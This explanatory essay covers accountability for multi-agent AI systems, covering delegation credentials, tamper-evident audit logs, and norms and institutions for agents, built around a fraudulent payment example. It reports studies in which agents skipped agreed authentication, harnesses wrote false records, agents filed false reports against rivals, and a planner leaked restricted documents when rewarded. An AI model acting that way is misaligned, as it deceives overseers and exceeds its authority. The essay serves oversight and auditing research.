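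The planning agent should give each of the other agents only the authority it needs. The payment agent gets authority for one transfer, the checking agent may read the bank's register, and the search agent gets no access to money. In South and colleagues' version, the receiving agent restates its limits in structured form, and the user or the first agent approves them. This still depends on how a model interprets the instructions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter method called CAPMAS. A model selects the scope, but the token is a macaroon, a credential whose holder can add restrictions but not remove them. A mistaken model could still choose too wide a scope, but never one wider than the planning agent's own.

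The search agent belongs to another company, so it has no reason to trust the firm's provider, and the firm has no reason to trust it. In South and colleagues' scheme, each provider vouches for its own agent. The planning agent presents its credential, and the search agent asks the firm's provider to confirm it. Before doing so, the firm's provider checks with the other company's provider that the search agent is genuine. The two agents then swap roles and repeat the process.

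Before it sends the money, the bank verifies the signatures, confirms that the delegation token refers to a valid user and a valid agent, and compares the order with the limits. These checks can fail if two copies of the payment agent present the same token at the same moment, because both may pass before the bank has recorded either transfer. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes that the system reserve the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit in one indivisible step, and only then issue a single-use credential.

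The bank also needs to know that the right agent is presenting the token. NIST warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it, and that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is to make the agent prove that it holds a secret key matching the token. Another, used in a system called MiniScope, is to keep reusable credentials away from the agent and have an intermediary make the permitted requests.

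The token expires on Friday evening, or earlier if the manager revokes it. Revocation works only if the bank checks whether the token has been revoked. South and colleagues note that a service could accept delegation tokens directly and skip the full login process, but it would be less sure that the tokens are still valid. A bank that did this might accept a token the manager had revoked a minute earlier. The manager would also have to stop any agents to which the planning agent had passed authority, and Chan and colleagues observe that there is no established method for determining when an agent has created others. Short expiry times limit the damage from both problems, but revoking a token does not recover money that has already been sent.

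### Standards and adoption in late 2026

Published specifications cover several parts of this process. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced to connect models to tools and data, now has an authorisation specification based on OAuth 2.1. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find and authenticate one another across companies. Each agent publishes a card with its name, address, skills and login requirements, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains. This card contains much less than the one Chan and colleagues propose, and the agent's own side writes it. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, MCP and A2A standardise authentication and broad permissions but do not tie authority to single operations. An investigator learns much less from a permission to "make payments" than from a permission to pay one supplier once.

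Payment companies have gone further. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user authorises a transaction through a signed mandate that contains its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the details. *Provable Authority* also lists a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants.

Registries are more fragmented. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes two Ethereum standards, ERC-8004 and ERC-8126, for discovering and registering agents. Business platforms increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in its own format, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). One agent might therefore appear in three registries under three names, with nothing to show an investigator that the names belong to the same agent.

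NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to develop voluntary guidelines, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026) set out ten design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them: every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, its access should be minimal and temporary, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions.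 NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

There is much less evidence of actual use. *AI Identity* names one company, Block, that runs a full set of identity standards for its agents in production, and calls this one of the first real-world validations. This shows that the approach can work inside one company, which controls both the agents and most of what they connect to. Tests of AgentDID with many agents at once measured its speed, not how many organisations want it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members build identity systems, told NIST that what organisations have put in place does not match the detailed control that users and agents expect. NIST says that work on binding a consumer agent's credentials to its user's identity is still at an early stage.

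Even a sound protocol fails if an agent can choose to ignore it. *Toward Web 4.0* cites an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which language-model agents could authenticate each other with signed credentials but occasionally agreed not to. The program around the model should therefore enforce the check, as it should the conditions on the payment plan.

### Privacy, power and agents outside the scheme

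If agents book people's travel, read their email and pay their bills, a record of what the agents do reveals much about their users' lives. An OpenID Provider could follow an agent from one service to the next. South and colleagues say the provider can give each service a different pseudonym for the same agent, which stops services from linking their records but hides nothing from the provider. Verifiable credentials go further, because the agent can present them without involving a central provider each time and can disclose only the facts a service needs. The bank, for instance, might learn the payment limit but not the manager's other instructions. For stored records, Chan and colleagues suggest that most users of the data see only totals, and that investigators obtain identifiable logs only when they show a compelling need. These measures reduce surveillance, but somebody must still be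 able to connect the pseudonym to a person after a harm if anyone is to be held accountable.

Whoever issues identities could also decide who may take part. If banks and shops accepted only agents from a few certified deployers, users would have to choose among those deployers, even if their logging was intrusive or their support for a particular language was poor. Chan and colleagues suggest an open alternative modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that automatically issues free security certificates to websites. Its example suggests that costs could be kept low, but the comparison is only partly apt. Let's Encrypt confirms that an applicant controls a web address, which a program can check in seconds. Confirming that an agent represents a real company with authority over a bank account takes more work, and someone has to pay for it. Chan and colleagues also suggest requiring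 identifiers only for high-risk tools and larger businesses, which would give issuers less power.

Chan and colleagues concede that a voluntary scheme will not cover the people most likely to misuse agents, who have the least reason to identify their agents. Such a scheme can still make identified agents easier to trust and unidentified ones easier to refuse, and the law could treat users who follow the standards more leniently when something goes wrong. These incentives work where an agent needs someone's permission, as it does at a bank. But a fraudster doesn't need permission to plant a false account number on a web page, and an agent doesn't need it to read the page.

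### Permission is not causation

Every credential in the payment case could be valid. The manager authorised the payment, the planning agent passed on no more authority than it had, and the bank checked everything before it sent the money. But the account number was already false when it reached the payment agent. A mandate that included the number would have protected the false number from later changes and proved that the firm had authorised exactly this transfer.

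The delegation chain is also misleading about who contributed to the loss. The payment agent used the most authority, but it followed its instructions. The search agent had no authority over the firm's money, and the checking agent contributed by omission. If a fraudster planted the number, he does not appear in the chain. No token shows which of these contributions would have prevented the loss if it had gone differently.

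A valid credential also does not show that an agent does its job well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a separate profile for claims about reliability, alongside the credential that states who is acting and with what authority. The firm could have confirmed that the search agent was genuine, belonged to the company it claimed to represent and had permission to answer, and still have received the wrong number.

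## Records that let an auditor reach a verdict

Credentials establish what each agent had permission to do, but an investigator needs records from the run to learn what the agents in the payment case did. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that nobody can hold an agent system to account without such records. Many systems already keep logs for finding bugs, but these may be useless to an outsider who has to decide whether an agent broke a rule. Nian and colleagues therefore determine what the record must contain from the verdict an auditor has to reach.

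### The five parts of a verdict

They write a verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding on whether the action complied with a stated policy or violated it, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the evidence. Each part depends on a condition the system must meet, and two metrics measure how well it does so.

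| Part | Condition | Main metrics | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Action recoverability | Coverage: share of relevant actions in the record. Fidelity: share of the needed fields that survive for each recorded action | The transfer, its amount and its account number |
| Context | Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases in the record; amount of activity in the missing phases | Retries, refusals and approvals before the transfer |
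| Compliance | Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from violation to detection | Whether a person approved the transfer |
| Responsible party | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the principal; average length of chain recovered | Payment agent, planning agent, finance manager |
| Integrity | Evidence integrity | Strength on a four-level scale; time needed to verify the record | Whether anyone could have altered the log |

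The metrics come in pairs because a log can score well on one and badly on the other. Suppose four actions in the payment run matter: the request for bank details, the check, the instruction to the payment agent and the transfer. A log with an entry for each has a coverage of 4/4 = 1. But if each entry keeps only two of the five fields an auditor needs, the log's fidelity is 2/5 = 0.4, and the auditor may know that a transfer took place without knowing which account received the money.

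Context can change the meaning of a fully recorded action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log shows only the final email, an auditor can't tell an ordinary message from an attempt to get around the policy.

A run counts as auditable when coverage, fidelity and the other essential metrics reach thresholds that the deployer sets, but Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set them. Coverage is also hard to measure because it requires a count of all the relevant actions, including those missing from the log. Researchers can supply that count in a test, but an auditor who has only the log cannot. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phases, since an auditor may not be able to tell from a log whether a phase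 never happened or nobody recorded it.

The records also don't fully support the fourth part of the verdict, because even a complete delegation chain omits the faulty check. For joint outcomes, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph of which component's output influenced which action. The graph would include the checking agent, but it would not show how much of the responsibility belongs to that agent.

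### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the firm has a rule that a person must approve any transfer above 10,000 euros before the payment agent sends it. After the loss, an auditor finds this entry:

```
action:   transfer
agent:    payment agent
amount:   40,000 EUR
account:  ...4417
sent:     4 September, 15:12
```

No entry in the log has a field for approval, so the auditor cannot tell whether the manager approved the transfer in another system or nobody looked at it. The auditor can report neither compliance nor a violation, so the rule is undecidable from this record, and more entries in the same format would not change that.

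Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a rule needs, and let R be the set of fields that the record preserves about the steps relevant to that rule. By their definition, an auditor can decide the rule from the record only if F ⊆ R. If any field in F is missing from R, the outcome is ⊥, their symbol for undecidable. The result follows immediately from the definition, and they say it is not deep. In practice, though, it means that whoever designs the log format determines, long before any incident, which rules anyone will be able to check.

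The definition is a little too strict. A transfer of 500 euros complies with the firm's rule whether or not the log has an approval field, because the rule applies only above 10,000. For the 40,000 euros the field is essential. Now suppose the system had recorded it:

```
approved by:       finance manager
approved:          4 September, 15:10
approved account:  ...4417
approved amount:   40,000 EUR
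```

The approval came two minutes before the transfer and covers the same account and amount, so the payment complied with the rule. If the approval had come at 15:20, the payment would have violated it. The auditor can reach a verdict in either case. But a verdict of compliance does not clear everyone, because the manager approved a false account number. The firm can conclude from that verdict that its rule was too weak to prevent the loss and that the inquiry should turn to the checking agent.

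An empty approval field is harder to interpret. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the original paper, treats a missing approval as a violation only if the log that should hold it is complete for the period. If the firm lost an hour of that log while moving its storage, an auditor cannot decide whether the rule was broken during that hour, and the loss is a separate record-keeping failure.

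It also matters who wrote the approval field. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires a permission from its authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment. The server's complete log has no such permission, so the email violated the policy. The click proves only that the chat window logged a confirmation under somebody's account. In the payment case, an approval that the payment agent records itself is weaker evidence than one that the bank's own system records. Neither record can show what the manager understood when she approved the number.

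All of this applies to what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which a program can check against fields. A rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer" needs someone to judge what a text means, and they leave such rules as an open problem.

### What chaining and signing prove

An auditor can't rely on an approval field if the firm could have filled it in after the loss. Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. A level 1 log is append-only, so the storage system accepts new entries but prevents anyone from deleting or reordering old ones. An auditor still has to trust that system, because the entries themselves would not reveal a change.

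At level 2, the log links its entries by hashes, short codes that change whenever the data change. Each entry's hash covers its own content and the previous entry's hash, so hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ), where eᵢ is the content of entry i. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built a simple version in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, with a program that recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first entry that does not match. If someone at the firm replaced the false account number in entry 7 with the correct one, the program would report entry 7.

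A person who controls the whole log can defeat this by changing entry 7 and then recomputing every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for recording agents' permissions and tool calls, addresses this by copying the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. A rewritten chain will then end in a hash that differs from the outside copy.

Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider confirm who issued the entries without relying on the original system. But the firm holds its own signing key, so it could rewrite the log and sign the new version. Zhao and colleagues point out that a valid signature cannot rule this out unless another party holds an earlier checkpoint. Also, if the firm signs its log only after the payment goes wrong, the signature cannot show whether anyone changed the log before then.

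### Why a signed record can still be wrong

A log may be false even if nobody has altered it. In most agents, one program, called the harness, calls the model, runs the tools and writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a harness called aider, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

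Records can also be incomplete without any sabotage. When a model sends several tool calls at once, SWE-agent, a widely used harness for software tasks, rejects the reply without recording either the reply or the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent's records looked complete but lacked tool calls, for this reason or a similar one.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked language models and people to identify the altered copies. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. A majority vote among three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

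Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot confirm compliance from an agent's log alone, however well they read it. Suppose an agent's signed log lists three emails, all properly approved. The agent may have sent only those three, or it may also have sent a fourth without approval and left it out of the log. The log and its signatures would be identical in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer in both, and "every email had approval" would be wrong in the second. Violations are easier to prove than compliance. An auditor can refute the firm's claim that every email had approval with one authenticated email and a complete list of approvals that does not cover it, but supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any email missing from the log.

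That evidence has to come from a second system that keeps its own record, such as a mail gateway that every email must pass through. Dai and colleagues tested this approach on software agents. They recorded, from outside the harness, everything that passed between it and the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. They then compared this record with the harness's own. Entries found only in the outside record were omissions from the harness's record, and entries found only in the harness's record were fabrications or alterations. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. The researchers wrote some of the further exceptions after seeing those records, so a later test, with the rules fixed beforehand, is the better guide to false alarms. On runs with a model from a third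 company, that test found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

These were software tasks of at most seven minutes. The method also assumes that whoever runs the outside recorder is honest. An auditor can check this if the model's provider keeps its own copy of each call. In the later test, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the outside record exactly.

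A second writer can prove that an agent sent a message, but not that the message was true. In the payment case, it could show that the search agent returned the false number. It would be more useful against the checking agent, because if the second writer logged every outgoing request and none went to the bank's register, the report that the number was "verified" could not be right.

### How far current systems are from this

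Nian and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence, all from tools that they or their co-authors built. The first concerns how far public agent software falls short. It comes from a scanner, described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), that inspects code and settings without running the agent. The scanner reported 617 security findings in six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It rated 269 of the findings critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

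These findings are only a proxy for auditability. Nian and colleagues reason that a project that neglects basic security is unlikely to meet the harder demands of an audit, but none of the 617 findings shows that a project fails to log approvals, and a secure program may keep no log. The count may also include false alarms. The scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws on its own benchmark, with six false alarms. But when a later version scanned OpenClaw, a personal assistant, an automatic review classed 615 of the 680 findings as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges.

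Dai and colleagues, a different group, measured one of the five conditions more directly. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a second model from another company also found none. People did not check the models' answers to this particular question.

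The second kind of evidence is about how much record-keeping slows an agent. Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools, examines each tool call before it runs, allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed and chained entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is too small to justify not keeping records. The test does not show that an auditor could reach a verdict from these records, which identify the agent that made a call and the session, but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

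The third kind of evidence is for cases where the logs are gone and only the final text remains, perhaps because someone pasted an agent's answer into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides a signature in the choice of words. A language model scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks from those with high scores. The method shifts these scores slightly, in a pattern set by the agent's secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys can later move a window along the text and calculate how well the tokens in it fit each agent's pattern. The agent whose pattern fits best is the likely author, and a change in the best fit marks where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

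The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent when four to six agents worked in a chain, star or tree arrangement. Two older language models, asked to divide up the text without the hidden signal, assigned less than 33% correctly. The signal did not significantly reduce accuracy in tests on arithmetic and school mathematics.

The researchers also report "agent-level attribution" of between 21.5% and 24.5% on transcripts of failed runs from which they had removed all agent identifiers. This figure measures how often a further procedure, working from the recovered authorship, named the agent responsible for the failure, not how much of the text was assigned to its author. Without the hidden signal, the same procedures scored between 0% and 4.17%, and with the identifiers intact they reached only 33% to 54%. The signal therefore restores a good part of the accuracy lost when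 identifiers are removed, but an auditor who relied on the result would still blame the wrong agent about three times in four.

Recovery also requires every agent to have used its key from the start. Heavy rewriting erodes the signal, and the researchers did not test attempts to remove or forge it. The signal would probably help little with the false account number, because a model copying a number has no choice of words in which to hide a pattern.

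Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not carried out a complete audit of any deployed system and did not study commercial agents. The three studies make the parts look feasible, but it is still unknown whether the parts work together.

### Cost, confidentiality and retention

Records can be small if they point to content instead of copying it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for each entry in a hash-chained log. At that size, a run with a thousand entries needs half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day need half a terabyte. The messages and documents that the entries point to also need storage. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the outside record had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, and their own version took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their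 whole file at every step.

Confidentiality is a harder problem than storage, since the fields an auditor needs are often the ones a firm wants to protect. If the firm deletes the approver's name to protect her privacy, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the approval rule was followed. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, encrypting or redacting sensitive fields, and storing hashes instead of content, but they do not establish which of these would leave enough information for an audit. A hash would let an auditor who already has the account number confirm that it matches the record. The hash should include a secret value, though, because otherwise someone could hash every possible account number until one matches. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only the fields the rule needs, which is sensible but requires the firm to have written its rules first.

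Deleting an old entry normally breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the content of each entry and calculating the chain from a hash of the content and the decision. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, leaves the entry in place and records the erasure in the chain. An auditor can still verify the chain and prove that the system allowed a transfer on 4 September, but she can no longer find out which account it went to. Firms therefore need to retain the content for longer than harms usually take to come to light. A supplier, for example, may not complain about a missing payment for months.

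### Logs that belong to different companies

The firm, the search company and the bank each hold part of the record in the payment case. Solozobov notes that even within one company, a model's log and the log of the business rules around it may have different formats and retention periods, which leaves a gap between them. Trade secrets and fear of blame make it still harder to combine records across companies. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several parties could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record.

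Some partial remedies need little trust. The planning agent could attach a reference number to its request, and every company that handled the request could store that number with its own entries. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes a single shared type of chained entry, written each time information passes between components or sessions, so that an investigator could link the entries afterwards. If the firm and the search company also stored a hash of the reply containing the account number, neither could later claim that the reply had contained a different number.

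None of this would reveal which web page the number came from, because only the search company knows that. Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask a vendor which party writes each record, and whether the buyer or an auditor it appoints can obtain it. The firm should ask before it connects its agents to the search company's, and put the answer in the contract, because after a loss of 40,000 euros the search company would have a strong reason to refuse to hand over its records.

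## Rules for agents and ways of enforcing them

A complete record may show that the checking agent never contacted the bank's register, but this is a violation only if a rule required the contact. A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, and an agent can break it, unlike a physical limit. Researchers who study normative multi-agent systems write norms down separately from the agents' programs so that both agents and auditors can consult them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the "social laws" that Shoham and Tennenholtz described in 1995. A designer imposes these laws on every agent to prevent clashes, and each agent chooses its own actions within them.

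### Obligation, permission and prohibition

The usual notation comes from deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright introduced in 1951. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set out its standard version. OA means that A is obligatory, PA means that A is permitted, and ¬ means "not". Forbidding A is the same as obliging someone not to do A, so a prohibition is O¬A. Two equivalences connect these expressions:

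- ¬PA is equivalent to O¬A. If the payment agent may not send the money, it must refrain from sending it.
- ¬OA is equivalent to P¬A. If the manager need not approve a small transfer, she may leave it unapproved.

Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so PA follows from OA.

This logic sometimes conflicts with the ordinary meaning of "or". In classical logic "A" implies "A or B", so "the payment agent must ask for approval" implies "the payment agent must ask for approval or send the money". An agent that relied on the second sentence alone could comply by sending the money. Philosophers call this Ross's paradox. With permissions, the problem is a missing inference. A manager who says the agent may pay from the current account or the reserve account means that either will do, but under the standard logic the agent cannot infer that it may use the reserve account.

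Conflicts between norms matter more for payments. Suppose the firm obliges the agent to pay by Friday and forbids it to pay an unverified account, but on Friday the bank's register is offline, so the agent cannot verify the account. The agent then has a duty to pay and a duty not to. Because obligation implies permission, the standard logic treats these two duties as a contradiction and gives no way to choose between them. A designer therefore has to add exceptions or rank the norms so that the stronger one prevails. Other norms apply only after someone has broken a norm. For example, an agent that has paid an unverified account might have a duty to alert the bank at once.

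### A grammar for rules

A formula such as O¬A does not state whom the norm binds or what happens if they ignore it. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom divided institutional rules into five components, and later versions of the grammar add the object. A rule for the checking agent looks like this:

| Component | What it specifies | In the payment case |
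|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Whom the rule binds | The checking agent |
| Deontic | Must, may or must not | must |
| Aim | The action | compare |
| Object (added later) | What the action is done to | the supplier's account number |
| Condition | When, where and how | with the bank's own register, before any transfer above 10,000 euros, |
| Or else | The consequence of a breach | or else the firm withdraws the agent and the manager in charge of it must explain the omission. |

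Crawford and Ostrom would call this statement a norm if it lacked the "or else", using the word more narrowly than it is used here. If it also lacked the "must", they would call it a shared strategy, which merely describes what the checking agent does. A system prompt that tells an agent to verify account numbers is usually only a norm in their sense. For a statement to count as a rule, they also require another rule or norm that assigns somebody to monitor compliance and apply the consequence. The firm would need, for instance, to have an auditor compare the checking agent's reports with the register's log every month. Otherwise, it would learn of the omission only when the supplier complained.

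### Roles, scenes and permitted messages

An electronic institution organises whole interactions, somewhat as an auction house decides who may bid and when the bidding closes. Marc Esteva and others developed the idea around 2001. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe it, an institution specifies roles, scenes, the messages that each scene permits and the transitions between scenes, but nothing about how the agents work inside. The payment could have four scenes:

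| Scene | Roles | Permitted messages | What ends the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier details | Buyer, information provider | Request a number; supply it with a source; decline | A number with a source |
| Verification | Checker, bank register | Query; match; no match; unavailable | A match |
| Approval | Payer, manager | Request approval; approve; reject | An approval |
| Transfer | Payer, bank | Order; confirm; refuse | A confirmation |

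A program between the agents passes on only the messages that the current scene permits, so the payer cannot order a transfer during verification. Only the bank can take the role of register, so the checking agent cannot declare a match by itself. Esteva and colleagues built a program of this kind, AMELI, in 2004.

Roles also limit who can give orders to whom. Dignum and Dignum point out that a boss can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting, but not to buy coffee and bring it to the boss's home. Similarly, the buyer's role might let the planning agent ask the search company for bank details but not for its other customers' records.

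This arrangement suits the payment case because the firm does not need to know how the other company built its search agent. But both companies must send their messages through the institution, which offers no protection if the payment agent can reach the bank another way. The search agent's false number would also be a valid message in the first scene, so catching it would depend on the register.

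### Preventing violations or responding to them

Regimentation makes a forbidden act impossible, as when the institution stops a payer from ordering a transfer too early. Enforcement lets the act happen, then detects it and imposes a consequence. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also list meta-governance, which means revising the norms themselves after the system has failed.

Regimentation has an advantage when nobody can undo the act, since a sanction does not bring back 40,000 euros. However, a program can block only acts that pass through it and that it can recognise in advance. It can compare an amount with a limit, but it can't reliably block misleading sentences in an email to a supplier. Enforcement can cover such cases later, if someone notices them and the evidence is sound. Reports from other agents are not enough by themselves. In the simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*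 (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), badly behaved agents filed false reports against their competitors. A simple scheme removed any agent that another agent had reported, and in two of three environments it removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

Dignum and Dignum object to treating norms purely as constraints on what an agent can do. In their view, a norm's importance shows when people decide to break it. Their example is a driver who speeds to hospital because his partner is in labour. Nobody would blame him, but a car that could not exceed the limit would keep him from speeding, just as it would reckless drivers.

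The firm would face the same problem on the Friday when the register is offline. Suppose the supplier will stop deliveries on Monday unless it receives the money. The manager calls the number in the signed contract, confirms the account with someone she has known for years, and makes the payment. She has broken the rule about the register, but she has served its purpose and has a good explanation. A system that blocks every violation would leave the supplier unpaid. If it kept no record of blocked attempts, the firm would not learn how often its rule stops legitimate payments.

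The case for strict blocking is also strong, because an urgent request to skip a check is exactly what a fraudster would send. A sensible compromise would be to block the agents but let a named person override the block, with a record of who did so and why. Someone who can answer for the decision then chooses whether to break the norm. This works only if overrides are rare enough for that person to think about each one.

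### Language models as readers of norms

To judge such exceptions itself, an agent would first need to understand the norms. In older systems, people had to encode each norm by hand. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) proposed in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* that agents use language models to discover norms, reason about them and choose actions that comply. In their example, a child under three asks a care robot for a large pair of scissors. The robot's model identifies two norms that the request would violate, and the robot offers to fetch safety scissors if the child's mother agrees. In an early test in 2024, He and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 recognised norm violations in household stories with 62.5% to 100% accuracy, depending on the type of norm.

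Later models do well when the norm is familiar. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 30 short stories and 30 comic strips. These covered knocking on doors, littering, queueing, punctuality and offering a seat to the elderly, all norms that almost any adult knows. The questions included whether someone had broken the norm and whether a bystander scolded them. The models averaged 95% on the stories and 84% on the comic strips. They did worst, with a median accuracy of 75%, on stories in which a person also punishes bystanders for failing to punish the violator. Crawford and Ostrom's "or else" depends on this kind of second-level rule.

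Models score lower when they have to supply the norm themselves. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 9,000 generated scenes in which a person makes an ambiguous request, such as asking for "the mug" when one mug is clean and two are dirty. The expected mug is the clean one if the person is serving drinks and a dirty one if they are cleaning up. On average, the models chose the expected object 44% of the time. When the researchers added a list of the norms and a formal description of the scene, the average rose to 71%, and GPT-4.1 went from 57% to 99.6%. The formal description alone barely changed the average, so nearly all of the gain came from the list of norms. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings, because in the human study on which the scenes were based, people chose only the expected object in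 between 31% and 65% of responses, depending on the norm.

There is much less evidence about conflicts between norms. Abrams and colleagues included two, one of them about whether a tidying robot should deal with hazards before dirty items. Their headline scores combine these with the other scenes. Human participants agreed least on these two, choosing only the expected object in 37% and 31% of responses, so even a separate score would rely on an uncertain standard. A firm that wants its agents to put verification before a deadline should therefore state that ranking.

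Ozeki and colleagues directly tested how models reason about norms, using 640 problems about obligation and permission. They report that even the best models were often inconsistent in basic steps, such as inferring "permitted" from "obligatory". The models also tended to accept conclusions that agreed with common sense, whether or not they followed from the premises. The wording may explain some of the inconsistency. One example of the step to permission goes from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". A careful reader could reject this, because "can choose" suggests that one may also choose not to.

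Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yuan and others, which found that models were consistent with some societies' norms but conflicted with others'. Dignum and Dignum argue that models learn mainly from Western data and so miss the values behind norms elsewhere, but they do not measure this. In 2024, Savarimuthu and colleagues wrote that culture-specific data are hard to obtain and that models perform worse in languages with few written resources. They still expected researchers to make good progress on most of the models' limitations in the near future. A firm could not learn from this work how well a current model would understand the business customs of a supplier in another country.

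Communities often enforce norms that nobody explains to newcomers, and models are poor at working them out. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a small model in a group that debated exam questions under an arbitrary hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with an invented word. If the newcomer broke the norm, the others withheld their reasoning. Newcomers that had only a memory of past debates rarely learned the norm, even with a frontier model. Adding components that inferred a norm and edited the newcomer's messages helped, though unevenly.

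These components also copied individual members' habits that nobody enforced. In one case the norm required a particular symbol, but the components inferred a rule requiring that symbol, a second one and two irrelevant words. The researchers then capped answers at 200 words and gave some members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With the strongest model in these components, Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and compliance fell by more than half. Children in comparable experiments copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The norms were deliberately meaningless, so the results are weak evidence about rules with an evident purpose, but they are a good reason to give agents the rules in writing.

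### The POLIS experiment

A written rule still has to hold when an agent would gain by breaking it. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this. The single-author preprint, released in August 2026, is the first study from the POLIS research programme and covers 5,280 simulated episodes, 2,304 of them in the main test.

In each episode of the main test, a planning agent working for one organisation holds a restricted document and needs a specialist to complete a task. It can use an internal or an external specialist, but the document may go outside only after approval or after a form of sanitisation that the document's owner has authorised. The external route always earns 10 points without approval and 9 with it. The internal route earns between 10 and 2, so the incentive to send the document out improperly grows as that value falls. With no rule,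 the planner never did so when the internal route earned 10 points, but it did in 20.8% of episodes when that route earned 2.

The experiment compared six arrangements, each in 384 episodes spread over four model families:

| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
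| Detailed written rule plus the original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that trusts changeable local permissions | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that trusts the original authority | 0 | 367 |

A guard here is a program that checks each action before it takes effect. All 22 violations under the local guard came from scenarios in which ordinary work on a document could change the permission the guard checked, while the owner's original restriction still applied. The guard worked as designed, but that permission no longer matched the owner's decision. The other guard checked actions against the original restriction and accepted only recognised changes to it, such as an approval.

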